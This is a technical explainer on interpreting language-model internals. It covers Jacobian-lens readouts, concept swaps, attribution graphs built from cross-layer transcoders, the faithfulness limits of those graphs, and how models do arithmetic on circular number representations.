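If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Suppose the later layers in the two-dimensional example swap the two coordinates. Then $J_\ell$ turns (4, 1) into (1, 4), and the readout correctly puts "Spain" first. On the spider prompt in Gemma, the J-lens shows "spiders" from layer 21, about five layers before the logit lens does, and switches to "legs" and "claws" at layer 25.

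Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with a known hidden step. The J-lens recovered the step most reliably on every set. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and larger on arithmetic, poetry and multilingual prompts. It was also the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token through most of the network. The researchers consider this an advantage, because the directions that best predict an answer are not necessarily the ones the model uses to compute it.

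The readout applies $J_\ell$ to the whole state, although derivatives describe only small changes. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give a reason why this can work. Let $f(h)$ be the average final state, over the current and later positions, that follows from a hidden state $h$. If hidden states had a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

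The right-hand side is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of $f(h)$ from $h$. If hidden states are Gaussian, the average of local effects is therefore also the best linear summary of how $f(h)$ depends on $h$. Real hidden states are not exactly Gaussian and the later layers are not linear, and both departures add error. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, both errors grew with a layer's distance from the output. This may be one reason J-lens readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a network.

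The average also depends on fewer positions than its formula suggests. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs had most of the influence. Many of these pairs linked a position to its own output or one close by, and others involved a few positions that affected or drew on much of the text. A lens they built from only the most influential 10 to 20 per cent of positions recovered intermediate concepts better than the standard J-lens, which therefore includes many positions that mainly add noise.

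### Short lists and concept swaps

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a J-lens vector, the direction in layer $\ell$ that belongs to one token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the same state can be written as a sum of J-lens vectors in many different ways. To get a short list of active concepts, Gurnee and colleagues approximate the state with a few of them:

$$h_\ell \approx \sum_{k \in S} c_k v_k, \qquad c_k \ge 0, \qquad |S| \le 25$$

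Here $S$ is the set of chosen tokens, $v_k$ is the J-lens vector of token $k$, and $c_k$ is its strength. The J-space is the set of all points that such short sums can produce. The limit is 25 because, in the middle layers at a typical position, further vectors improved the fit no more than random directions did. These short sums explain at most a tenth of the variance in the model's states. Much of what they leave out seems to concern syntax and other bookkeeping.

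To exchange one concept for another, the researchers put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s \; v_t]$. They read the state's coordinates along both, exchange the two numbers and write the result back:

$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the exchange, and $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which corrects for any overlap between the vectors. Suppose the vectors $v_s$ for "spider" and $v_t$ for "ant" both have length one and a dot product of 0.6, and the state is $3v_s + 0.5v_t$ plus a remainder at right angles to both. Plain dot products would give 3.3 for spider and 2.3 for ant, because each includes part of the other concept. The pseudoinverse gives 3 and 0.5. After the swap, the state is $0.5v_s + 3v_t$ plus the same remainder.

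This edit replaced "spider" with "ant" in the earlier example and had success rates of 54 to 70 per cent on two-step questions in three Claude models. The researchers drew each replacement at random from the same category as the original concept, so they did not hand-pick easy pairs. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions changed the answer less often in all three models.

The swap also works on plans. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and Sonnet 4.5 ended that line with "coming fight". With "fight" swapped for "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead. The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, from "coming" to "morning", so the model was already using the planned ending to choose its wording.

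These swaps use directions that the J-lens supplied, and other parts of the state might have the same effect. To check, the researchers built a separate representation of each hidden step by averaging the states from prompts that implied the step through different clues, then subtracting the average over all the steps. The J-space part of this representation accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of its variance. Across 90 questions, swapping that part alone changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials, against 28 per cent for the much larger remainder. When the researchers swapped the remainder but held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, the success rate fell to 6 per cent. Most of the remainder's effect had apparently come from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

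### Ruling out a hidden answer

The J-lens vector for "ant" might already contain some of the answer "6", just as a vector for Spain might already contain some "Paris" or "Madrid".

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping either the intermediate concepts or the answers over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. If a hidden piece of the answer were responsible, both kinds of swap would work at the same depth, but the intermediate swaps worked earlier, by a median of 17 per cent. Because this is a median, the depths may still overlap on individual questions.

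For a sharper test, the researchers gave Opus 4.5 the arithmetic problem (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, which has the intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49. None of the three numbers was readable in roughly the first third of the network. They then rose in the ranking together and separated around layer 71, where 21 reached the top. 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers.

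Activation patching based on average states, which does not use the J-lens, gave the same order. Replacing 21 around layer 71 changed the answer, as did replacing 42 around layer 79. Replacing 49 changed the answer only in the last few layers. For this sum, each number became prominent at the depth where the model used it.

The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the same sum and inserted the number 63 at different steps. Replacing 42 with 63 changed the model's top answer to 70, which is 63 + 7, and replacing 21 with 63 changed it to 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If the vector for 63 merely contained an answer, it should have pushed the model towards the same output both times. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" also gave 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. But swapping the inputs 4 and 17 had almost no effect, which suggests that the model did the first addition outside the J-space.

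Success with these sums did not extend to every task involving numbers. In the test that applied one swap to several questions, 42 of 48 country swaps produced the predicted answer at ordinary strength, but none of the 48 number-word swaps did. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that do not match the J-lens vectors for number words.

### Visible but unused, used but invisible

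Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a concept that is readable but has no effect to a scoreboard, which records a game without changing it. A concept can be a working step in one task but not in another. With the Spanish passages, "Spanish" was readable in all four tasks, but only two depended on it. Across eight passages, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer on essentially every question that asked the model to name the language or use it to look something up. The swap had little effect when the model continued the text or had to spot a French sentence among the Spanish ones.

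A test with line widths shows the opposite failure, in which the lens misses information the model uses. Researchers gave the model short passages with line breaks at a regular width, and it continued them with line breaks at about the right column. It must therefore have kept some measure of line length, yet no numbers appeared among the top lens tokens. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks, but this adds little evidence because the readout held few numbers to replace.

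When the researchers instead asked how long the lines of one such passage were, the model answered 46. Numbers now appeared in the readout at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S", as expected if a number in the forties had become one in the sixties. Numbers appeared at even more positions in this version, although the model never had to output one. Eleven passages gave the same overall pattern.

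A trace built only from lens readings can therefore include steps the network did not use and omit steps it did. The omissions may matter less for deliberate multi-step questions than for routine processing. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The removal hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. It also harmed performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, as one would expect if the written steps store the intermediate results instead.

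The J-lens misses some steps because it has one vector per token, and many words take several tokens. On a question whose hidden step was photosynthesis, its closest readout was the fragment "phot". An alternative, the template lens, has vectors for about 12,700 whole words, each derived from the average state just before the word would naturally appear. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". Swapping the template lens vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer to "German", but swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names did not. However, the template lens sometimes skips the hidden step and reads out the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does.

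### Several candidates at once

A lens returns a list of words but doesn't show how they are connected. "Spain", "Venezuela", "Madrid" and "Caracas" could all rank highly on the Valencia prompt whether the model was following two paths or following one while also representing some related words.

Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, made an early case that models can follow two or more reasoning paths in parallel. They used the logit lens on open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. In one example, they asked Llama-2-13B for the first letter of the colour of a banana. Several colours, including yellow, brown and green, became active in the middle layers, and letters replaced them from around layer 30. They proposed that the model first produces a set of possible intermediate answers, then applies the second step to all of them together.

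To test this on a larger scale, the researchers used 6,547 questions about celebrities' birthplaces, such as the calling code of the country where someone was born. For each question, they collected the scores of 117 countries at a middle layer into a vector $a_1$ and the scores of the possible final answers at the last layer into a vector $a_2$. They then fitted a single matrix $Q$ for each of 14 question types:

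$$a_2 \approx Q\,a_1$$

From about two-thirds of the way through the models, the country scores explained on average more than half of the variation in the final scores for questions left out of the fitting. For calling codes in Llama-2-13B, they explained 86 per cent. Averaged over the question types, the countries' middle-layer scores predicted the final result better than the answers' own middle-layer scores did. The matrices also worked, less accurately, for invented people with no birthplace to recall.

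These figures link intermediate answers to final ones, but they could arise even if each hidden state held just one country, because the regression could still learn which code belongs to which country and predict the output well. The order of the candidates is stronger evidence for several at a time. The ten most active countries and their matching answers tended to have similar rankings, so a country in second place usually went with an answer near second place. Overlapping directions could produce some of this as well. A state that contains only Spain will give Portugal a fairly high score if the two directions are similar, and the same may hold for Madrid and Lisbon. Shalev and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not show direct causality.

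A better test would change one candidate and leave the others alone. On the Valencia prompt, an experimenter could remove Venezuela from the hidden state and keep Spain. If both countries affect the output, the score for "Caracas" should fall while the score for "Madrid" stays about the same.

A lens can easily exaggerate the number of candidates. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by having Sonnet 4.5 read lists of 80 words. They counted a word as present if it ranked in the lens's top 25 at any of the middle layers. After the model had read only "shark", the readout contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When all the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole list was present after the model had read the first few. With unrelated words, only about six of those already read were present at once, and just one or two in any single layer. The many related words in a readout therefore seem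 to represent a single category. Candidates for a reasoning step, such as countries, colours or numbers, are usually related too, so they are especially likely to appear together without representing separate paths.

Another experiment replaced a country's input embedding in ordinary sentences with a blend of two countries' embeddings, $(1-\alpha)e_B + \alpha e_A$. It then measured, without using a lens, where each hidden state lay on the line between the states for pure $B$ and pure $A$. In the early layers, the state followed the blend smoothly. From about layer 38, it lay close to one country's state or the other's and switched sharply between them as $\alpha$ increased. At the most ambiguous blends, most middle-layer states for individual sentences lay toward one country or the other rather than halfway between them.

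This is a reason for caution about methods such as Soft Thinking, which feed averaged embeddings to models not trained on them. It is weaker evidence about the Valencia prompt, where the model would derive both countries from an ordinary word. The sharp change at layer 38 also suggests that something changes in the model itself at the depth where J-lens readings become clear, and that the early noise is not purely a fault of the lens.

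Claude can sometimes hold two ideas at once. When the researchers told it to think about citrus fruits and farm animals while copying a sentence, both subjects often appeared at the same token, about as often as in a control that combined separate prompts. When they paired citrus fruits with a silent sum, one appeared at only 9 per cent of the positions where the other did, compared with 29 per cent in the control. Holding two concepts at once is evidently easier for Claude than holding one during a calculation. Neither test involved two chains of reasoning towards one answer.

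### When the answer appears before the step

In the account by Shalev and colleagues, intermediate answers come first and final answers are derived from them. *Layer-Order Inversion* tests that order on longer chains. Its main method, Patchscopes, copies a hidden state into a placeholder in a separate description prompt, then checks which entities appear in the model's continuation. The study used questions that the models answered correctly and whose component facts they could also recall.

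In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the final answer became readable at an earlier layer than the first intermediate result in 37.2 per cent of questions that chain two facts, 46.0 per cent of those that chain three and 69.8 per cent of those that chain four. These percentages cover only questions where both could be read. On the four-fact questions, the answer first became readable at layer 4.2 on average, and the first intermediate result at layer 5.6.

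Those two averages come from different places in the question. The researchers looked for the answer at the last token and for the intermediate result at the end of the subject's name. Since each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, an answer that appears early at the last token cannot influence the subject's position. But the order was also reversed at the last token alone, where the first intermediate result appeared at layer 19.4 on average.

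This pattern may not be general. In GPT-J, an older open model, the four-fact averages were in the expected order, with the first intermediate result at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5. Patchscopes can also produce common place names by chance when it reads a shallow layer, and a single chance match counts as an early appearance. The order in Llama 3 remained the same under two filters for such matches, though one of them reduced the gap to less than 0.2 layers.

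*Layer-Order Inversion* explains the early answers by treating the output as a sum over possible paths $\pi$:

$$P(e_n \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid x)\,P(e_n \mid \pi, x)$$

$x$ is the question and $e_n$ the final answer. One path works through the facts in turn, while another recalls the answer directly from the wording of the question. To test whether the early recall affects the output, the researchers replaced individual activations with ones from a run in which they had added noise to the subject. In GPT-J, disturbing shallow states near the end of the question lowered the probability of the right answer more than disturbing the subject did. In Llama 3, those late positions mattered much less than the subject. Llama 3 shows the clearest reversal in order, but it gives weaker evidence than GPT-J that its early answers affect the output.

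The 2026 result shows that not every intermediate step becomes readable before the answer. It is weaker evidence against the link that Shalev and colleagues found, because the two studies measure different things. Patchscopes identifies the first layer where an entity can be read, while the regression uses the strength of whole sets of candidates. A weak "Madrid" signal from direct recall could appear early, followed by a strong "Spain" signal that has more effect on the final answer. A model can recall a fact such as a capital directly, but it usually has to work out the result of an unfamiliar sum, which may be why the arithmetic steps in Claude appeared in order.

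Direct recall may also explain why swapping the intermediate concept fails to change the answer. A lens reading cannot confirm this explanation, because it shows what a state contains but not which earlier parts of the network put it there.

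## Tracing separate routes to an answer with attribution graphs

An attribution graph estimates, for one prompt and one output token, which parts of the network added each item to a hidden state and which later parts used it. Most of its nodes are features, and its edges show how strongly each feature affects the others.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build attribution graphs, and Lindsey and colleagues used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The basic approach comes from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), which applied it to how GPT-2 compares numbers.

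### From a network to a graph

Neurons make poor nodes for a graph, because one neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. The first step is therefore to train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLP layers using a much larger set of features, few of them active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations are

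$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x^\ell)$$

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The imitation of the MLP output $y^\ell$ adds up what the features of this layer and all earlier layers write there:

$$\hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the error of the imitation plus a penalty on active features:

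$$L = \sum_\ell \lVert \hat y^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W^\ell_{\mathrm{dec},i}\rVert\, a^\ell_i\right)$$

Here $W^\ell_{\mathrm{dec},i}$ concatenates all the vectors that feature $i$ writes, and $\lambda$ and $c$ control the penalty. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model that is easier to read, but its errors build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues tested one on an 18-layer model, using prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. The two models agreed on the most likely next token for only half of the prompts.

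The researchers therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They copy the attention patterns, which set how much each head draws from each earlier position, from the real model's run and hold them fixed. They do the same with the rescaling factors. They add back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and position as an error node, a vector with no interpretation and no inputs. These corrections guarantee that the replacement reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right.

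With attention and rescaling frozen, each feature's direct effect on the input to a later one is linear. Take a source feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and position $c_s$, and a target feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$. The edge between them is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W^{\ell_s\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec},s}\right)^{\!\top} J_{c_s,\ell\,\to\,c_t,\ell_t}\; W^{\ell_t}_{\mathrm{enc},t}$$

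The formula multiplies the activation of $s$ by how well the vectors it writes line up with the direction that $t$ reads. The Jacobian $J$ accounts for how attention heads and the residual stream carry those vectors from $s$ to $t$. Unlike the matrix in the Jacobian lens, $J$ is specific to a single prompt and leaves out paths through the MLPs, because those appear in the graph as other features.

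The edges into a feature add up to its total input. On the Valencia prompt, suppose a Spain feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5, so it contributes 3 to a "say Madrid" feature. A "say a capital" feature contributes 2 and an error node contributes 1, for a total of 6. If the threshold is 4, "say Madrid" is active. Without the Spain feature, the total would be 3 and "say Madrid" would be inactive.

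### Pruning and scoring

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the size of every edge, ignoring its sign, and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If $M$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence of each node on each other node, along paths of every length, is

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

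The researchers remove nodes and edges with little influence on the output, then manually group features with similar roles into supernodes. For instance, one prompt activated three features for the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, mattered. The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked in every case.

Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph covers. Completeness is the share of the input to influential nodes that comes from features or prompt tokens instead of error nodes. The replacement score is stricter, since it counts only influence that can be traced from the output back to the prompt. Suppose the output gets 80 per cent of its input from features, and those features get 80 per cent of theirs from the prompt. Completeness is then 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64.

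One example graph for the 18-layer model had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With ordinary transcoders, whose features write to only one layer, the scores for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37. Pruning lowers completeness further, so a graph small enough to read leaves out a substantial part of the computation. A graph for another prompt, which asked for an acronym, had a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

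These scores measure coverage, not whether the model works the way the graph suggests. Researchers test that by editing features in the real model. They usually set a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation, then check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues chose the next three cases from their successes. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

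### Dallas to Austin, with and without Texas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. Both sets of features activate a group of "say Austin" features. The graph also contains a direct route from Dallas to Austin that bypasses the Texas features.

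The state and the request for a capital are evidently separate inputs to the answer. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but didn't affect the Texas features. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

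For the swap test, the researchers took California features from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps to places outside the United States sometimes needed stronger activation, possibly because features for those places fit less naturally into a circuit about states.

These tests are stronger evidence for the two-step route than for the shortcut. Both routes start at Dallas, so suppressing Dallas disables both. Swapping the state shows that it can determine the answer, at least at the strengths used, but doesn't show how much the shortcut contributes without intervention. An experimenter could measure that by removing Texas while keeping Dallas intact and seeing how much support for "Austin" remains, although backup routes could hide part of the effect.

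Ameisen and colleagues report a clearer test of two parallel routes in the 18-layer model, which completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One route ran from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and another ran from the name to basketball. Suppressing either route affected the answer strongly and the other route much less, as expected if the two ran side by side and met near the output.

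### Adding 36 and 59

In the graph for 36 + 59, the size route runs from features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to a feature for a sum near 92. The last-digit route runs from features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9, through a feature for that pair of endings, to a feature for sums ending in 5. If the size route narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, only 95 has the right last digit. The graph also has a route of intermediate precision, so describing only two routes is a simplification.

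The features for pairs, which Ameisen and colleagues call lookup table features, exist for a mathematical reason. Before the threshold, a feature that reads two numbers $x$ and $y$ directly has an input of the form $g(x) + h(y)$. Now suppose it should detect every sum equal to 5. It must be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

$$[g(1)+h(4)] + [g(2)+h(3)] = [g(1)+h(3)] + [g(2)+h(4)]$$

If both terms on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network needs an intermediate step that recognises particular combinations.

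Suppressing the feature for the ending 6 shut down the whole last-digit route and left the size route mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the feature for the ending 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92, from 6 + 6. The two tests support the separation between the routes, but they don't show exactly what the last-digit route computes when half its input is missing. Suppressing the size features weakened the size route and left the last digit intact.

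Claude's schoolbook explanation of this sum matched neither route. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer 95 again in the longer prompt that asked for the explanation and found the same sets of features, so the prompt had not changed the computation. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from how it learned to do them.

The pair feature also appears in text that contains no written sum. In one passage, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That year is 36 years after 1959, the year before the first volume, so its last digit comes from adding 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 feature with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature performs the same addition across contexts, since a memorised answer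 to "36 + 59" could not explain the change.

### Two endings for one line

The rhyming couplet involves competing candidate words rather than routes that combine. Its first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and the graph traces the last word back to those features.

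The researchers tried suppressing both candidates and adding a feature for "green" at different tokens. The last word changed only when they made this edit at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they also inserted "rabbit" or "green" at that point, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," for example, inserting "green" led to "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

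In the graph for the word "like", the features for the planned rhyme, "rabbit", activated features for comparisons, which favoured "like". This helps explain why suppressing "rabbit" could change the wording earlier in the line as well as the rhyme.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

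### What fixed attention leaves out

The method copies the attention patterns from the real run, so it can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why. Sometimes the whole computation lies in selecting which token to take information from, and the graph doesn't explain that selection. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the next word is "Sally", and the graph only traces it back to the earlier "Sally". For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B beside 1945 but leaves out how the model picked that option.

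Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. An attention head scores each earlier position by comparing the vector there, $x_k$, with the vector at the current position, $x_q$. If both are sums of features, $x_q = \sum_i a_i v_i$ and $x_k = \sum_j b_j u_j$, the score splits into one term for each pair:

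$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \left(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_j\right)$$

The full version also has bias and error terms. The largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend where it did. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributed to every edge in the graph.

In the Sally example, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. Removing the aunt-or-uncle features from "Sally" in these heads' comparisons made the model output common names for aunts instead. For the question about the war, the heads attended to features that mark a correct answer, and moving those features to another option changed the model's answer.

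When Kamath and colleagues asked a model whether a banana is yellow, they found no clear sign of the steps they had expected, which were recalling the colour of bananas and then comparing it with "yellow". Some heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour fitted, and others did so when it clashed. Replacing one "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads appeared to check "18 + 5 = 23", again without a clear sign that the model had computed 23 first.

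The extension describes the residual stream with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a state as a short sum of features. This makes effects through the MLPs nonlinear, so an edge may hold only very close to the original prompt. A head's scores also compete across positions, and the method cannot automatically show why a head did not attend to the alternatives.

### Missing parts and misleading labels

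Error nodes can hide the start of a route. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled capitals to ask Claude for malware, and it refused. Nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. The graphs also show only active features by default, so they omit features that others have suppressed, even when that suppression affects the answer. For example, features for a familiar name can suppress a "can't answer" feature, which helps explain why the model answers at all.

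A feature's label can be wrong even when the feature is active. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it makes more likely. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features, both apparently about green, that were active when the model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature was connected mainly to features for colour codes, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question asked for green's colour code.

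The researchers then collected ten groups of similar-looking features in which only one affected the output, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. On a scale where 0 means that the one that affected the output always came first, the model scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated the features. Showing it their downstream connections as well improved the score only to 0.381.

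### When the stand-in computes differently

The most serious risk is mechanistic unfaithfulness, in which the transcoder reproduces the model's values through a different mechanism. A graph could then accurately describe how the transcoder computes those values but misrepresent how the model does.

Editing the real model should reveal this, but part of the usual test passes automatically. Cross-layer features write to many layers, so researchers use constrained patching. They choose a range of layers and calculate the edited MLP outputs there from the original run. The model runs freely only after the last of those layers. Within the range, no MLP can react to the edit, so an edited feature can affect others only directly. The graph's edges already represent these direct effects, so the test is guaranteed to agree with the graph there.

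In layers after the edited range, the graph can fail in two ways. A direct effect may be real but too weak to matter beside mechanisms the graph missed, or a chain of several steps may exist only in the transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output, such as "Sacramento". Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention patterns fixed during their edits, so those tests could not detect routes that work by redirecting attention. They usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes a successful result more likely.

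Their broader checks gave mixed results. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. When they made the same edit in the model and in its local replacement, the changes one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The differences grew over the following layers, so short links in a graph deserve more trust than long chains.

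Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note, shows how training can produce the wrong mechanism. The network to be imitated takes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. On varied data, a transcoder learns these two features for each input, as it should. Olah then made one data point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, account for 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder learned a new feature that recognises the whole point and reproduces it:

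$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The transcoder memorises this point because the sparsity penalty favours using one active feature over the three that the correct mechanism needs. Both mechanisms give the right output at $p$, but they differ when an input changes. Lowering $x_2$ from 1 to 0.9 has no effect on $y_1$ in the real network, but it lowers the memorised feature's contribution to $y_1$ by $0.1\lambda$. A graph of the transcoder would therefore contain a link between $x_2$ and $y_1$ that the real network does not have.

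Olah's proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match the network's derivatives as well as its outputs, by adding the penalty

$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{Transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

This removed the memorised feature in the toy model, although some of the remaining features were slightly off. A perfect match may not be desirable in a language model, where feature superposition probably blurs the derivatives.

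Cross-layer features can also hide steps in the model's reasoning, because the penalty grows slowly as a feature writes to more layers. A feature that writes equally strongly to four layers has a joined vector only twice as long as one that writes to a single layer, so its penalty at most doubles. Four separate features of the same strength would incur four times the penalty. Training can therefore favour one early feature over a chain of later ones, even if the model uses the chain. Ameisen and colleagues saw a possible case with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With ordinary transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers. With the cross-layer version, the Copenhagen features appeared only in the first layer, and the exchange disappeared. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the omission matters to anyone counting reasoning steps.

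### A test on a known mechanism

Researchers can check the method by applying it to a mechanism they already partly understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this with GPT-2 Small, using prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". A sensible completion is a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found in 2023 that certain MLP neurons raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones, depending on the year in the prompt.

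Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, built a graph for the 1711 sentence and then varied the year to see what the main features did. Many of them promoted larger numbers, so the graph did contain the right kind of feature. But the most influential feature for the output "18" promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the year in the prompt, including 62 when the starting year was 90. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was 11, so it worked more like an entry in a table than a comparison. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones and also responded to phrases such as "pros and cons".

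The graph had thus recovered relevant parts but not the same mechanism. Some of the mismatch may arise because Goodfire selected features using a single prompt, while the 2023 study combined results from many. Goodfire also measured each feature's direct effect on the output in isolation, although features may work together.

A broader limitation could also explain it. According to a joint report by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others from several laboratories that had reproduced the method, transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures because they are trained to preserve information but not its shape. If a model stores numbers along a curve, the transcoder may replace the curve with many separate features for particular numbers. The graph would then show how the model handled one sum but obscure the rule it applies to all sums.

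### Sums on several circles at once

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) started instead from the geometry of the representations in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model. They asked it questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six places round the circle in which it represents months. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* gives a shorter account of the same work.

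The addition uses several circles, each with its own period. On a circle of period $T$, the number $n$ sits at the angle $2\pi n/T$, so numbers that differ by a multiple of $T$ share a position. The main periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The model adds on all the relevant circles in parallel:

| Period | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
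| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The first three circles cannot distinguish 14 from 4 or 24, but the fourth can. The larger circles separate 14 from 34 and beyond. The small circles are useful because neighbouring numbers lie far apart on them. Consecutive numbers are 180 degrees apart on the circle of period 2 and only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of period 100. When the researchers switched off the two neurons for period 2, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

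To find where the addition happens, Feucht and colleagues searched for directions in the hidden state that they could swap between prompts with predictable results. At the last token, swapping the directions for the starting month worked more than 95 per cent of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after that MLP, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, which suggests that the MLP had already combined the month with the number of months to add. The circle of months did not become readable at that position until layers 22 to 25, which is too late for the circle to have done the addition.

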